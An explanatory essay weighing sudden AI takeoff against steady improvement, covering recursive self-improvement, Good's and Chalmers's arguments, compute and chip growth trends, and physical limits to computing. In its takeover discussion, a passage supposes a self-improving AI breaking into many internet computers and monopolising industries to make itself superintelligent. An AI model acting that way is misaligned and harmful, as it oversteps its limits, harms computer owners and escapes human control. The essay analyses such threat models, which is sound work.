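# Could a machine become a quasi-god? Steady computer improvement and sudden AI takeoff

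## What is claimed and what is denied

Computers have improved exponentially for decades. Since the 1960s, some mathematicians and computer scientists have expected this steady improvement to end abruptly, when a machine redesigns itself faster and faster until it far surpasses every human being. Others expect computers to go on improving much as they have so far, in many places at once and in plain view. The two groups disagree about whether a machine could become a quasi-god, meaning a single machine so far beyond everyone else that no human, state or rival machine could resist it. Such a machine would not have to know everything or be able to do everything.

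It is a long way from a faster chip to a ruler of the world, and the case for the quasi-god covers it in six steps:

1. Computers keep improving. A dollar of hardware buys more arithmetic every year, and the trend carries on.
2. Improvement becomes ability. The extra computing makes machines better at intellectual work, up to the human level and past it.
3. Ability feeds back into improvement. AI systems contribute to the research that produces better AI systems, a loop that goes by the name of recursive self-improvement.
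4. The rise is sudden. Takeoff, the passage from roughly human ability to far more than human ability, takes days or months.
5. One machine gets it. The others stay behind.
6. That machine rules. Its ability turns into power over everyone else.

Idle Words' *Superintelligence*, the text of a sceptic's talk, similarly treats the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of the same name as a list of premises that must all be true. (Bostrom calls a lead big enough for the last step a "decisive strategic advantage".) But not everyone who expects an explosion relies on every premise. The Singularity Institute, a research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suspected that AI was mainly a software problem, and that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer capacity, would not solve it. Someone who agrees can drop most of step 1 and keep the rest.

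### The three denials

First, gradualists deny that exponential growth lasts forever. This challenges step 1, the continuing improvement of computers, and also the feedback in step 3, since a loop of machines improving machines must eventually run out of something. The general claim is hard to dispute. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) gives world population as a cautionary example. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and under a well-known 1960 model it would have reached infinity in 2026. In 2019 the United Nations instead projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

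The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, points out that the chain of improvements need not continue forever. A limited run, a hundred for example, would be enough if together they add up to superintelligence. He also thinks it unlikely that human thinking is anywhere near the physical limit. Growth must stop eventually, but it could stop after machines have become superintelligent, so the gradualist needs to show where it will stop, not just that it will.

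Gradualists also deny the suddenness in step 4, the idea that progress will be too fast for anyone to notice. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) held the view they have in mind in *Technological Singularity*. He foresaw "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", and thought that the event that triggered it might surprise even the researchers involved, who had believed they were only adjusting some parameters.

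Finally, gradualists deny that a single compact machine will dominate everyone else. They object to step 5 by claiming that the gains will not all go to one machine, which was the main dispute in the book-length debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. They object to step 6 by claiming that a machine with the gains would still not rule. Chalmers takes the explosion seriously but gives some support to this second claim. He counts taking over the world among the capacities that people care about, and remarks that many or most of these do not amplify themselves. Such a capacity would grow rapidly only to the extent that it is correlated with one that does amplify itself.

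None of the denials concerns step 2, the conversion of computing into ability, and only the one about endless growth concerns step 3. Yet the idea of an explosion comes from the feedback in step 3.

### Good's argument and its hidden premise

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Human intelligence would fall far behind, and the machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought it more probable than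 not that someone would build one before 2000.

The word "unquestionably" overlooks a premise. If a better machine can design a still better one, there will be a series of better and better machines, but the total improvement may be small. An explosion also requires each better machine to make the next improvement at least as easy as the last one. Chalmers calls his version of this the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He regards it as the most crucial assumption in the argument and the most promising one to challenge.

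The total gain in intelligence depends heavily on whether the percentage gain per generation holds steady or shrinks. If every generation of machines is 10 percent more intelligent than the one before, intelligence grows about 117-fold over fifty generations. Chalmers describes a possible failure in which a gain of 10 percent yields only 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine in this series is still more intelligent than its designer, as Good required, but none is more than about 21 percent above the starting point.

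Chalmers describes two other ways the premise could fail. There may be an upper limit to intelligence, or the more intelligent system may not be the better designer. He does not think any of this defeats the argument, since the thesis only has to hold for some type of system that people can build, over a limited range. But it does make the claim an open question of fact rather than "unquestionably" true.

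A second argument, which Chalmers calls the speed explosion, is often confused with Good's. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and that machines now do the research, running on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the researchers think twice as fast, the third takes six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. Yudkowsky published a version in 1996 and later marked the page obsolete. Physical limits on computing rule out infinitely many doublings. Speed and intelligence are also different things, and either could explode without the other. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life.

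The early forecasts have a mixed record at best. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and none was built. In 1996 Yudkowsky named 2021 as the year of the singularity, which did not happen. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, and that period has not ended. The missed dates count against the people who set them, but the premise about design could still be true.

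### Linear, exponential, super-exponential

People often say "exponential" when they mean "very fast". The word has a narrower meaning, and the argument about explosions depends on it. A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount in every period. It grows exponentially if it gains the same percentage in every period, so that its doubling time stays the same. If the percentage itself rises, and the doubling time shrinks, the growth is super-exponential. Here are three quantities that all start at 1 and all double in the first decade:

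| Year | Linear (adds 1 per decade) | Exponential (doubles every decade) | Super-exponential (×2, then ×4, ×8, ×16, ×32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 30 | 4 | 8 | 64 |
| 40 | 5 | 16 | 1,024 |
| 50 | 6 | 32 | 32,768 |

At year 10, nobody could tell from the totals which curve they were on. In the last column, the doubling time falls from ten years in the first decade to two years in the fifth. The doubling time never reaches zero, so the quantity never becomes infinite. In some equations with stronger feedback, the quantity does become infinite at a definite date, which is a sign that the model must fail before then.

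The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, claims that computing itself grows faster than exponentially. By his count, the computing speed a dollar buys doubled every three years up to 1950, every two years up to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He is the best-known popularizer of the singularity, yet he partly agrees with the gradualists. He accepts that growth rates stay finite and that the curve has no mathematical break, though he thinks its steep part will look like one to people who have not enhanced themselves. He also expects humans to merge with their machines, which leaves little room for one machine to rule over everyone else.

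Exponential growth at a fixed rate, by contrast, is common and usually undramatic. The computer scientist Ed Felten makes this point in a series of posts for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, beginning with *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*. His example is a savings account that pays 1 percent interest. The balance grows exponentially, but it doubles only about every seventy years, and no "wealth explosion" makes the owner unimaginably rich. Thorstad does a similar calculation for intelligence. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 percent a year, and it still takes twenty years if intelligence doubles every two years.

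One can reply that computers have improved by much more than 1 percent, an objection Felten addresses in his second post for CITP. He estimates that computing power grew 60 percent a year, doubling every eighteen months, for a total increase of roughly ten-billion-fold. He writes that this was a big deal but did not change the nature of human existence, because turning computing into things that people value has sharply diminishing returns. This seems fair as history, but it is weaker as a forecast than it looks, since people designed the computers through most of those decades and the loop in step 3 was hardly running.

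Felten's better argument addresses the loop directly, using an analogy with chess. Playing strength is usually measured by Elo rating, and a player with a 100-point lead is expected to win 64 percent of games. For more than thirty years, the ratings of chess programs rose in nearly a straight line, while their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms both grew exponentially. Machine design may follow the same pattern. If intelligence *I* improves at a rate proportional to log *I*, then after a time *T* it has grown roughly like *T* log *T*, barely faster than a straight line, and there is no explosion. Felten finds it very plausible that machine design works this way, though he does not claim to know it, and he puts the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion.

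The straight line in the chess record depends on the Elo scale. A 100-point lead gives a 64 percent chance of winning, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and every further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same factor. Linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chalmers had already noticed the general problem that any measure of intelligence on which the explosion argument works can almost certainly be rescaled, perhaps logarithmically, into one on which it fails. The chess record cannot be used to settle the question until someone specifies which scale matters for designing the next machine.

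Felten also claims in his first post that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows super-exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that human population growth rose from 0.001 percent a year to 0.01, then 0.1, then 1 percent, and that almost every measure of human output has a similar long-run history. Christiano agrees that growth rates cannot rise indefinitely, but he asks whether there is room for an economy that grows by 10 or 100 percent a year, which most people would call a singularity whether or not anything became infinite. That seems the right question, and showing that a literal infinity is impossible does not help answer it.

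### Speed, continuity and concentration

"Sudden" in step 4 can mean either fast or discontinuous, which means jumping well above the previous trend, and gradualists and their opponents often switch between the two meanings. A slow rise can contain jumps, and a fast one can follow a smooth curve that anybody with the data could have predicted. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, distinguishes speed from discontinuity and treats how far power and ability concentrate in a single system as a separate question. Several rival developers can advance together even when the rise is fast and smooth.

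Gradual progress can still be fast. The blog Astral Codex Ten compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous, in that points a millimetre apart are at almost the same height, but too steep to ski down safely. The blog was discussing a 2023 report by Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who modelled takeoff with no sudden jump. In his model, AI still took only about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and significantly superhuman systems followed within another year.

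Steady improvement may even lead to very powerful AI sooner than a sudden jump would. If early AI systems already speed up research a little, progress at any given date is further along than in a world where nothing happens until one key insight arrives.

Smooth growth can also go unnoticed for a long time. Kurzweil recalls that the internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years during the 1980s, and the public paid no attention. A decade later it grew at the same rate, from 20 million to 80 million nodes in two years, and everybody noticed. So even if progress is continuous, people may not see it coming.

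These distinctions tend to get lost in the debate because people hold the positions in bundles. Astral Codex Ten describes a school around Open Philanthropy that expects the rise of AI to be gradual and spread over many actors, and a school around MIRI that expects it to be sudden and singular. The bundling makes some sense because a fast rise widens small leads. If one developer is six months behind another on the same curve, the leader's AI is about 19 percent more capable when ability doubles every two years, and 64 times as capable when it doubles every month. This tendency weakens if the follower can copy what the leader has done.

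A machine might also gain power before it makes a great leap in ability. The online essay *Why AI may not foom* (to "foom" is to explode in the sense of step 4) argues there is a decent chance that a self-improving AI would grow relatively smoothly, at an exponential rate or less. In that case, a system only as capable as all the world's AI researchers together would advance the field at the rate they do, and would take decades to double its own intelligence. The essay still considers it a serious worry that the first such system might quickly monopolize many industries or break into many of the computers on the internet. It would probably then use the captured computing power to make itself superintelligent.

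## How computers get faster and cheaper

Computers do arithmetic with transistors, which are tiny electrical switches on silicon. From the 1960s until the mid-2000s, engineers made computers cheaper and faster by shrinking the transistors. Since then, shrinking them has increased speed much less, and AI developers have got most of their extra computing power by spending more money.

### Moore's law

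Moore's law began as a claim about cost. An integrated circuit, or chip, carries many components on one piece of silicon. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging over more of them, but it also makes a defect more likely, and the manufacturer has to throw defective chips away. So at any given time, there is a number of components per chip that minimizes the cost of each component. Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later a co-founder of Intel, put that number at 50 in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). He wrote that it had been doubling roughly every year, and expected it to reach about 1,000 in 1970 and 65,000 in 1975. He based this forecast on a line through only five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

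The forecast came true anyway, and Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, worked out why. The most complex chips had gone from a single transistor in 1959 to about 65,000 components. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines let manufacturers fit about 32 times as many components into a given area. Together, these changes account for about a 640-fold increase. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the surface on wiring and on the gaps between components.

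He expected chips to go on getting larger and their circuit lines finer. But designers had already filled most of the wasted space, so he thought cleverer design could add another factor of four at most. He therefore predicted that by the end of the decade the number of components on a chip would double every two years instead of every year. His figures support this, because without the gains from cleverer design, the increase over sixteen years was 640-fold, or a doubling about every 21 months.

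The two-year doubling, or 41 percent a year, is what most engineers now mean by Moore's law, and it roughly held for about four decades. It was a schedule used by chip companies rather than a law of nature, and they spent whatever it took to meet it.

### Why clock speeds stalled

Smaller transistors also switch faster. Moore noticed in 1965 that a smaller circuit could run at a higher speed for the same power per unit area. In 1974, Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM described a precise way to achieve this by shrinking every dimension of the transistor and reducing the voltage by the same proportion. This method is now called Dennard scaling.

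A simple formula shows why the recipe worked so well. The power a transistor uses for switching is proportional to *C* × *V*² × *f*, where *C* is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to raise the voltage by one volt), *V* is the voltage, and *f* is the clock speed, the number of steps per second. Suppose engineers shrink all the dimensions and the voltage to 70 percent:

- The area of each transistor falls to about half, so twice as many fit on the chip.
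- *C* falls to 0.7, *V*² falls to about 0.5, and *f* can rise to about 1.4.
- The power per transistor is 0.7 × 0.5 × 1.4, or about half of what it was.

A chip with twice as many transistors, each using half the power and switching 1.4 times as fast, can do 2.8 times as much switching while giving off the same heat as before. If chips improve this much every two years, total switching doubles about every sixteen months. That is close to the eighteen-month doubling of computing power that Felten used, which people often attribute to Moore. Moore gave a doubling time of one year and later two years, and he was counting components rather than measuring speed.

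But engineers could not keep reducing the voltage. A transistor leaks a little current even when off, and the leakage grows about tenfold every time they lower its switching voltage by 60 to 100 millivolts. By the mid-2000s, chips ran at around one volt and leakage accounted for a large part of their power. If the voltage stays fixed in the example above, each transistor uses about as much power as before (0.7 × 1 × 1.4 ≈ 1), but twice as many fit in the same area, so the heat from each square millimetre doubles with every generation.

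Chip companies responded by holding down the clock speed. Intel's Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz (3.8 billion steps per second) in 2004, and the company cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz version. Twenty years later, its fastest desktop processors peaked at around 6 gigahertz. If clock speeds had kept rising 1.4-fold every two years, they would have passed 100 gigahertz.

Transistors kept shrinking, though, and designers used the extra ones to put several processors on each chip. These processors work in parallel, which only helps with work that can be divided up. If a fraction *p* of a program can run in parallel, *n* processors run it 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*) times as fast as one does, a formula known as Amdahl's law. A program that is 95 percent parallel can never run more than 20 times as fast, even on a million processors, because the other 5 percent takes as long as before.

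Training an AI model suits parallel chips very well because it consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and a chip can compute the entries of the result separately. Graphics processors (GPUs), originally designed to calculate many pixels at once, are good at this. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) give this as a reason why AI chips have improved much faster than ordinary processors.

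The change from faster clocks to more processors also weakens the speed explosion argument, in which AI researchers think twice as fast each time their computers double in speed. A doubling now mostly means twice as many operations at once. A developer could use it to run twice as many AI researchers, or larger ones, but a single line of thought would not necessarily go faster. How much that matters depends on how much of the research has to be done one step after another.

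### Four quantities with four growth rates

People often cite "the growth of computing" without saying whether they mean transistor density, price-performance, the size of the largest computers or training compute. These grow at very different rates.

Transistor density, the number of transistors per square millimetre, is the closest of the four to what Moore counted. It now grows more slowly than his two-year doubling. Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2016, the P100, had 15.3 billion transistors on 610 square millimetres, and its H100 of 2022 had 80 billion on 814. Density rose about fourfold in those six years, or 26 percent a year.

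Price-performance is the number of operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys. The research institute Epoch AI estimates it by dividing the combined performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by the inflation-adjusted amount spent on them. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, reports growth of 49 percent a year since 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a slower rate for the longer term, a doubling every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or about 32 percent a year.

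The 49 percent is an average over a very uneven period. Epoch AI found that price-performance grew only 6 percent a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. Price-performance can also improve without any technical change when an existing chip gets cheaper. Epoch estimates that the H100's price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025.

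The third quantity is the computing capacity of the largest machines. Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers and fitted a trend to those that ranked among the top ten when they started up. The performance of these leading machines grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and early 2025. The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew about 1.6-fold a year.

This rate depends on which machines one compares. The record holder of early 2025, xAI's Colossus, had a little over 50 times the performance of Summit, the US government machine that held the record at the start of 2019, which implies growth of only about 1.9-fold a year. Summit was unusually large for its time and served general science, so the fitted trend is probably a better guide to AI. Growth has not slowed since. Epoch AI estimates the growth of the largest single data centre at 3.3-fold a year since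 August 2024, though its simulations, based on only ten record holders, ranged from 2.3 to 5.1. It expects no data centre to be much larger than the current leader, Colossus 2, until the second half of 2027.

Training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, has grown fastest of all. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 4 to 6. Training compute can grow faster than the machines' performance because developers also run the machines for longer, and because a training run doesn't have to use a whole machine. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company-owned supercomputers had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required.

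| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density (P100 to H100, 2016–2022) | 1.26× | 3 years | 10× |
| Price-performance (Epoch AI, 2023–2025) | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 54× |
| Leading AI supercomputers (Pilz and colleagues, 2019–2025) | 2.5× | 9 months | 9,500× |
| Training compute of the largest language models (Epoch AI, since 2020) | 5× | 5 months | 9,800,000× |

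The last column is only arithmetic, not a forecast. It shows how large the error can be when an argument starts with one of these quantities and ends with another. Someone who calls the growth of training compute Moore's law is off by a factor of hundreds of thousands after ten years.

### How much of the growth is money

If training compute grows 5-fold a year and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing each year, developers' spending must grow by a factor of 5 / 1.49, or about 3.4, a year, whether they buy more chips or use the same chips for longer. This is close to Epoch AI's separate estimate that the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year.

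Growth rates multiply, so the fair way to divide the credit between cheaper computing and higher spending is to count doublings. A 5-fold increase is 2.3 doublings. Cheaper computing accounts for just under 0.6 of them, or about a quarter, and spending accounts for the rest. The hardware's true share is probably somewhat higher, because Epoch's price-performance figure leaves out the extra operations chips can do at lower precision, while its training compute figures count all operations equally.

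If price-performance improves 1.49-fold a year, it improves 54-fold over ten years. (At 1.4-fold a year, nearer to the long-run trend, it improves 29-fold.) Training compute growing 5-fold a year would grow almost ten-million-fold over the same period. Even with the 54-fold improvement in price-performance, spending would have to grow about 180,000-fold, so a training run that cost $100 million at the start would cost $18 trillion at the end. Training compute cannot grow like this for another decade unless computing becomes cheaper much faster than it has so far.

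*How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites an Epoch AI estimate that more chips account for about 40 percent of the growth in training compute, longer runs for 33 percent and better chips for 27 percent. Among the five largest models at any time, the share due to more chips rises to 48 percent. Pilz and colleagues report that each year the largest company-owned machines grew 3-fold and training runs became 1.4 times as long. Multiplying the two gives 4.2-fold growth a year, which matches the measured growth in the largest training runs between 2018 and 2024.

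Both ways of dividing it suggest that AI has not relied on Moore's law alone. This partly helps the gradualist, since investors cannot keep multiplying their spending forever. But spending can also change much faster than chip technology. The computing capacity of newly sold AI chips grew about 6-fold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Transistor technology did not change that quickly, so a forecaster who expects steady growth because of Moore's law is also assuming that investment will be steady.

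### The research effort behind a steady curve

Even the steady part of the growth has become more expensive to keep up. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues measured the increase in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided the total research spending of the main semiconductor companies and equipment makers by the average wage of highly skilled workers. The result is roughly the number of researchers the money could hire, which is a better measure of effort than dollars because it removes the effect of rising salaries. They then compared this number with the growth in transistors per chip.

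The number of transistors on a chip grew at a steady rate of about 35 percent a year from 1971 to 2014, but sustaining that rate took 18 times as many researchers at the end as at the beginning. Research productivity fell by nearly 7 percent a year, halving about every ten years. If growth is proportional to research effort, as the authors assume, a workforce the size of 1971's could have improved the chips of 2014 by only about 2 percent a year. At that rate, the number of transistors would double every 36 years instead of every two.

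Semiconductor companies also do research unrelated to fitting more transistors on a chip, so the economists tried several ways of deciding which spending to count. Productivity fell steeply each time. They measure output in percentages, which is the right measure for judging whether exponential growth will continue. Measured by the number of transistors added, the researchers had become vastly more productive. Intel's first processor, in 1971, had 2,300 transistors, so doubling it meant adding 2,300 more, while by 2014 a doubling meant adding billions.

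Each doubling was harder than the last, and the line on the logarithmic chart stayed straight only because companies kept hiring. This undermines the common argument that a straight line means the next doubling will be no harder than the last one. If companies had stopped hiring, progress would have slowed even though no physical limit was near. Similarly, a sudden large increase in research effort from any source could push progress above the old line.

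### Chips in 2025 and 2026

Chip manufacturers name each generation of their technology, or process node, after a length in nanometres, although no part of the transistor is that size any more. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips. It began mass production of its 2-nanometre node in late 2025, and advertises a transistor density a little over 15 percent higher than a 3-nanometre version that entered production two years earlier. This is about 7 percent a year, compared with 41 percent under Moore's law. TSMC is also still making slow progress on the problem that ended Dennard scaling. Its new transistors have a gate that surrounds the channel on all sides, which reduces leakage, and the company promises 25 to 30 percent less power at the same speed.

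AI chips do not use the newest manufacturing process right away. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a 4-nanometre process, and the Rubin chips it started shipping in 2026 use a 3-nanometre one. Much of Blackwell's improvement over the H100 came from joining two large pieces of silicon in one package, which makes the chip more powerful but uses twice the silicon.

A lot of the recent improvement came from using less precise numbers. A computer can store a number in 32 bits, or round it to fit in 16, 8 or 4. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the number of operations a chip can do per second, and AI developers have found that models still work with a surprising amount of rounding. According to Epoch AI's overview of chips, developers have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room left to go lower. The three halvings from 32 bits to 4 give a one-time speedup of about 8 times.

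Much of the improvement from the P100 to the H100 came from sources other than smaller transistors. The H100 cost six times as much and, by Epoch AI's figures, did seventeen times as much computing per dollar, so it was about 100 times as powerful. It had about 5 times as many transistors and its clock ran about a quarter faster, which together account for a factor of 6 or 7. The remaining factor of about 15 came from lower precision and from circuits built specifically for multiplying tables of numbers. Designers can keep improving those circuits, but they can switch from general-purpose circuits to specialized ones only once.

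Longer training runs are another source of growth that will run out. Runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach nine months, the longest that makes economic sense, around 2027. Rather than train for longer than that, a developer does better to start later with better chips and methods. Once runs stop getting longer, 5-fold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold, unless developers bought chips even faster.

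Lower profit margins could provide one more gain of this kind. In Epoch AI's price data, Google's TPU v6e chip delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. But Epoch prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and the GB300 at what customers pay Nvidia, which includes Nvidia's large profit. Competition could lower Nvidia's prices, and computing would get cheaper until there was no more profit to cut.

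Moore faced a similar situation in 1975, when cleverness was running out and he expected the other sources of growth to continue at a lower rate. The lower rate for AI chips is harder to estimate. The performance of leading chips has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, but Epoch AI estimates growth of about 1.2-fold a year when specialized circuits and lower precision are excluded. Over ten years, the first rate makes a chip 110 times as powerful and the second 6 times. The second rate is probably too low, since designers have kept finding new kinds of cleverness for fifty years, but sustaining the first would require them to find replacements for gains they can make only once.

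## How long exponential growth can last

Bacteria in a dish multiply exponentially until the food runs low, and then their numbers level off. The simplest description of this is the logistic equation, which adds a brake to exponential growth:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*(1 − *A*/*K*)

Here *A* is the quantity that grows, *k* is the rate at which it would grow with unlimited room, and *K* is the ceiling. While *A* is tiny compared with *K*, the bracket is almost exactly 1 and growth is exponential. As *A* approaches *K*, the bracket shrinks to zero and growth stops. The graph is S-shaped.

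Nobody can tell from early data where the ceiling is. When *A* is 1 percent of *K*, it grows 1 percent more slowly than a true exponential, so a growth rate of 40 percent becomes 39.6 percent. If two quantities start at 1 and at first double every two years, but one has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other a million, they differ by less than 1 percent after nearly seven years, when each has grown about tenfold. Epoch AI's estimate of recent growth in price-performance ranges from 36 to 66 percent a year, so measurements of computers are much too rough to show such a difference.

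Raising the ceiling a thousandfold makes room for only about ten more doublings, or twenty years of growth at this pace.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, treats the logistic equation as exponential growth minus a damping term, *kA*²/*K*, which starts out negligible and later dominates. He suggests that an explosion in AI would have a damping term too. It could come from running out of things to improve. It could also come from the strain of a system's growing size and complexity, and growth might then stop far below any optimum. Real growth can also slow more abruptly than the logistic curve does. Processor clock speeds, for example, rose quickly until the mid-2000s and then almost stopped rising.

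### Matter and the speed of light

The computer scientist Nick Szabo used S-curves to argue against the singularity. He accepted that computers help to design better computers, and that growth could be exponential or even faster for a time. But under known physics, computing requires particles, and he argued that the number of particles within reach can grow at most as the cube of time. Nothing travels faster than light, so after *t* years a civilization can fill at most a sphere with a radius of *t* light years, whose volume grows as *t*³. Any exponential growth in computing must therefore eventually slow, unless someone discovers new physics. Szabo thought the true limit was probably much lower, since space is mostly empty.

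Cubic growth is slow compared with the growth computer users are used to. Its annual rate after *t* years is about 3/*t*, which is 10 percent after thirty years and 1 percent after three hundred. Ord also describes growth beyond the solar system as "slow and cubic", and notes that the Sun is one of about 200 billion stars in the galaxy. A process that doubled its energy use every two years would go from needing one star to needing all of them in 75 years, but light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

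Szabo's argument seems right, but the cube of time limits growth only after a civilization has used up the resources nearby. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and the world's AI data centres would have to double their power consumption more than fifty times to use all of it. A common reply to Szabo is therefore that the limit is too high to matter, but some other limits on growth are much lower.

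### Three physical limits

Nearly all digital chips use circuits called CMOS, which turn most of the electricity they use into heat. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the most operations such a chip could ever perform per joule of energy. They added together the energy needed to switch transistors and the energy needed to charge the wires between them.

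For the transistors, the researchers started with a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. It needs about 300 transistors, of which about a tenth switch at any one time, so an operation takes at least 30 switches and could take 3,000 with overheads. The energy used by the wires depends on their number and length, the voltage, and the charge that each centimetre holds per volt, which has hardly changed in fifteen years. Because all these values are uncertain, the researchers drew them at random from plausible ranges. Their central estimate for the ceiling is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule at 4-bit precision. That is equivalent to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ at 16 bits, or 207 times the 1.4 × 10¹² that Nvidia's H100 achieves.

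The efficiency of AI chips improved about 1.28-fold a year between 2010 and 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* If efficiency keeps improving at that rate from the 2022 H100, a typical chip in 2026 would still be a factor of 77 below the ceiling. Closing that gap would take 6.3 doublings, or about 18 years. The ceiling is uncertain by a factor of five in either direction (one standard deviation), so the time left could easily be 11 years or 24.

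This ceiling also limits how cheap computing can get. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000. If chips were free and reached the efficiency ceiling, and electricity prices stayed the same, computing would be about 2,300 times cheaper than in 2023. Price-performance growing 49 percent a year would reach that limit by the early 2040s.

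A different technology could go further. The next limit, found by the physicist Rolf Landauer, is that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The physicist Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that the information in an erased bit has to go somewhere, and it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. Ordinary chips erase information constantly. An AND gate, for example, turns two bits into one, which isn't always enough to recover the inputs.

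If each 4-bit operation erases 30 bits, one for each switch in the smallest circuit, Landauer's limit is about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations per joule at 16 bits. This is 190,000 times the efficiency of the 2026 chip, so reaching it would take 17.6 doublings, or 49 years. But bits stored with so little energy would often flip by accident. Ho and colleagues estimate that storing them reliably takes 10 to 100 times as much energy, which would bring the limit 9 to 19 years closer.

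Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer can avoid it by not erasing any. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could do any calculation using only reversible steps, whose inputs can be recovered from their outputs. In principle, such a computer can get back the energy it uses for each step. Lloyd reports that engineers have built reversible circuits that give off considerably less heat. A practical computer would still have to erase its errors, though. Ho and colleagues left reversible chips out of their estimate because these would require a very different design.

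Lloyd calculated the maximum speed of a one-kilogram computer of any design. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy *E* needs at least π*ħ*/2*E* seconds to change into a distinguishably different state, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant. A computer can therefore perform at most 2*E*/π*ħ* operations per second. If it could use its entire mass as energy, *E* = *mc*², a one-kilogram computer would perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. It would be a plasma at about a billion degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the entire output of the Sun.

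He also gives a lower figure for ordinary matter. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei, and if each stored one bit and changed it 10¹⁵ times a second, together they would perform 10⁴⁰ operations per second.

To compare this with a real chip, one can count how often its transistors switch. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and its clock ticks 1.83 billion times a second. If a tenth of the transistors switch at each tick, that makes about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switches per second, on a card that weighs about a kilogram. Chips of 2026 have several times as many transistors, so 10²⁰ switches per second is a reasonable round number.

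| Limit | Room above a 2026 chip | Doublings left | Years at present rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible CMOS chip (operations per joule) | 77× | 6.3 | 18 |
| Landauer's limit (operations per joule) | 190,000× | 17.6 | 49 |
| Lloyd's ordinary matter (operations per second per kilogram) | 10²⁰× | 66 | 98 |
| Lloyd's absolute bound (operations per second per kilogram) | 5 × 10³⁰× | 102 | 151 |

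The years in the first two rows assume that efficiency keeps improving 1.28-fold a year. The last two rows assume 1.6-fold annual growth, the rate at which the performance of leading chips has grown. Much of that growth came from gains that designers can make only once, so the years in those rows are probably far too low. Lloyd calculated 250 years for his own laptop at the pace of Moore's law, but thought it "highly unlikely" that the pace would last.

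The limits also interact. If Lloyd's ordinary-matter computer erased one bit per operation, it would give off at least 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, over 150 times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A machine anywhere near his figures would have to be almost perfectly reversible, and nobody knows how to build one. Those who call the ceiling practically infinite are right about physics in general, but present chip technology would reach its limit in less than two decades at its current pace.

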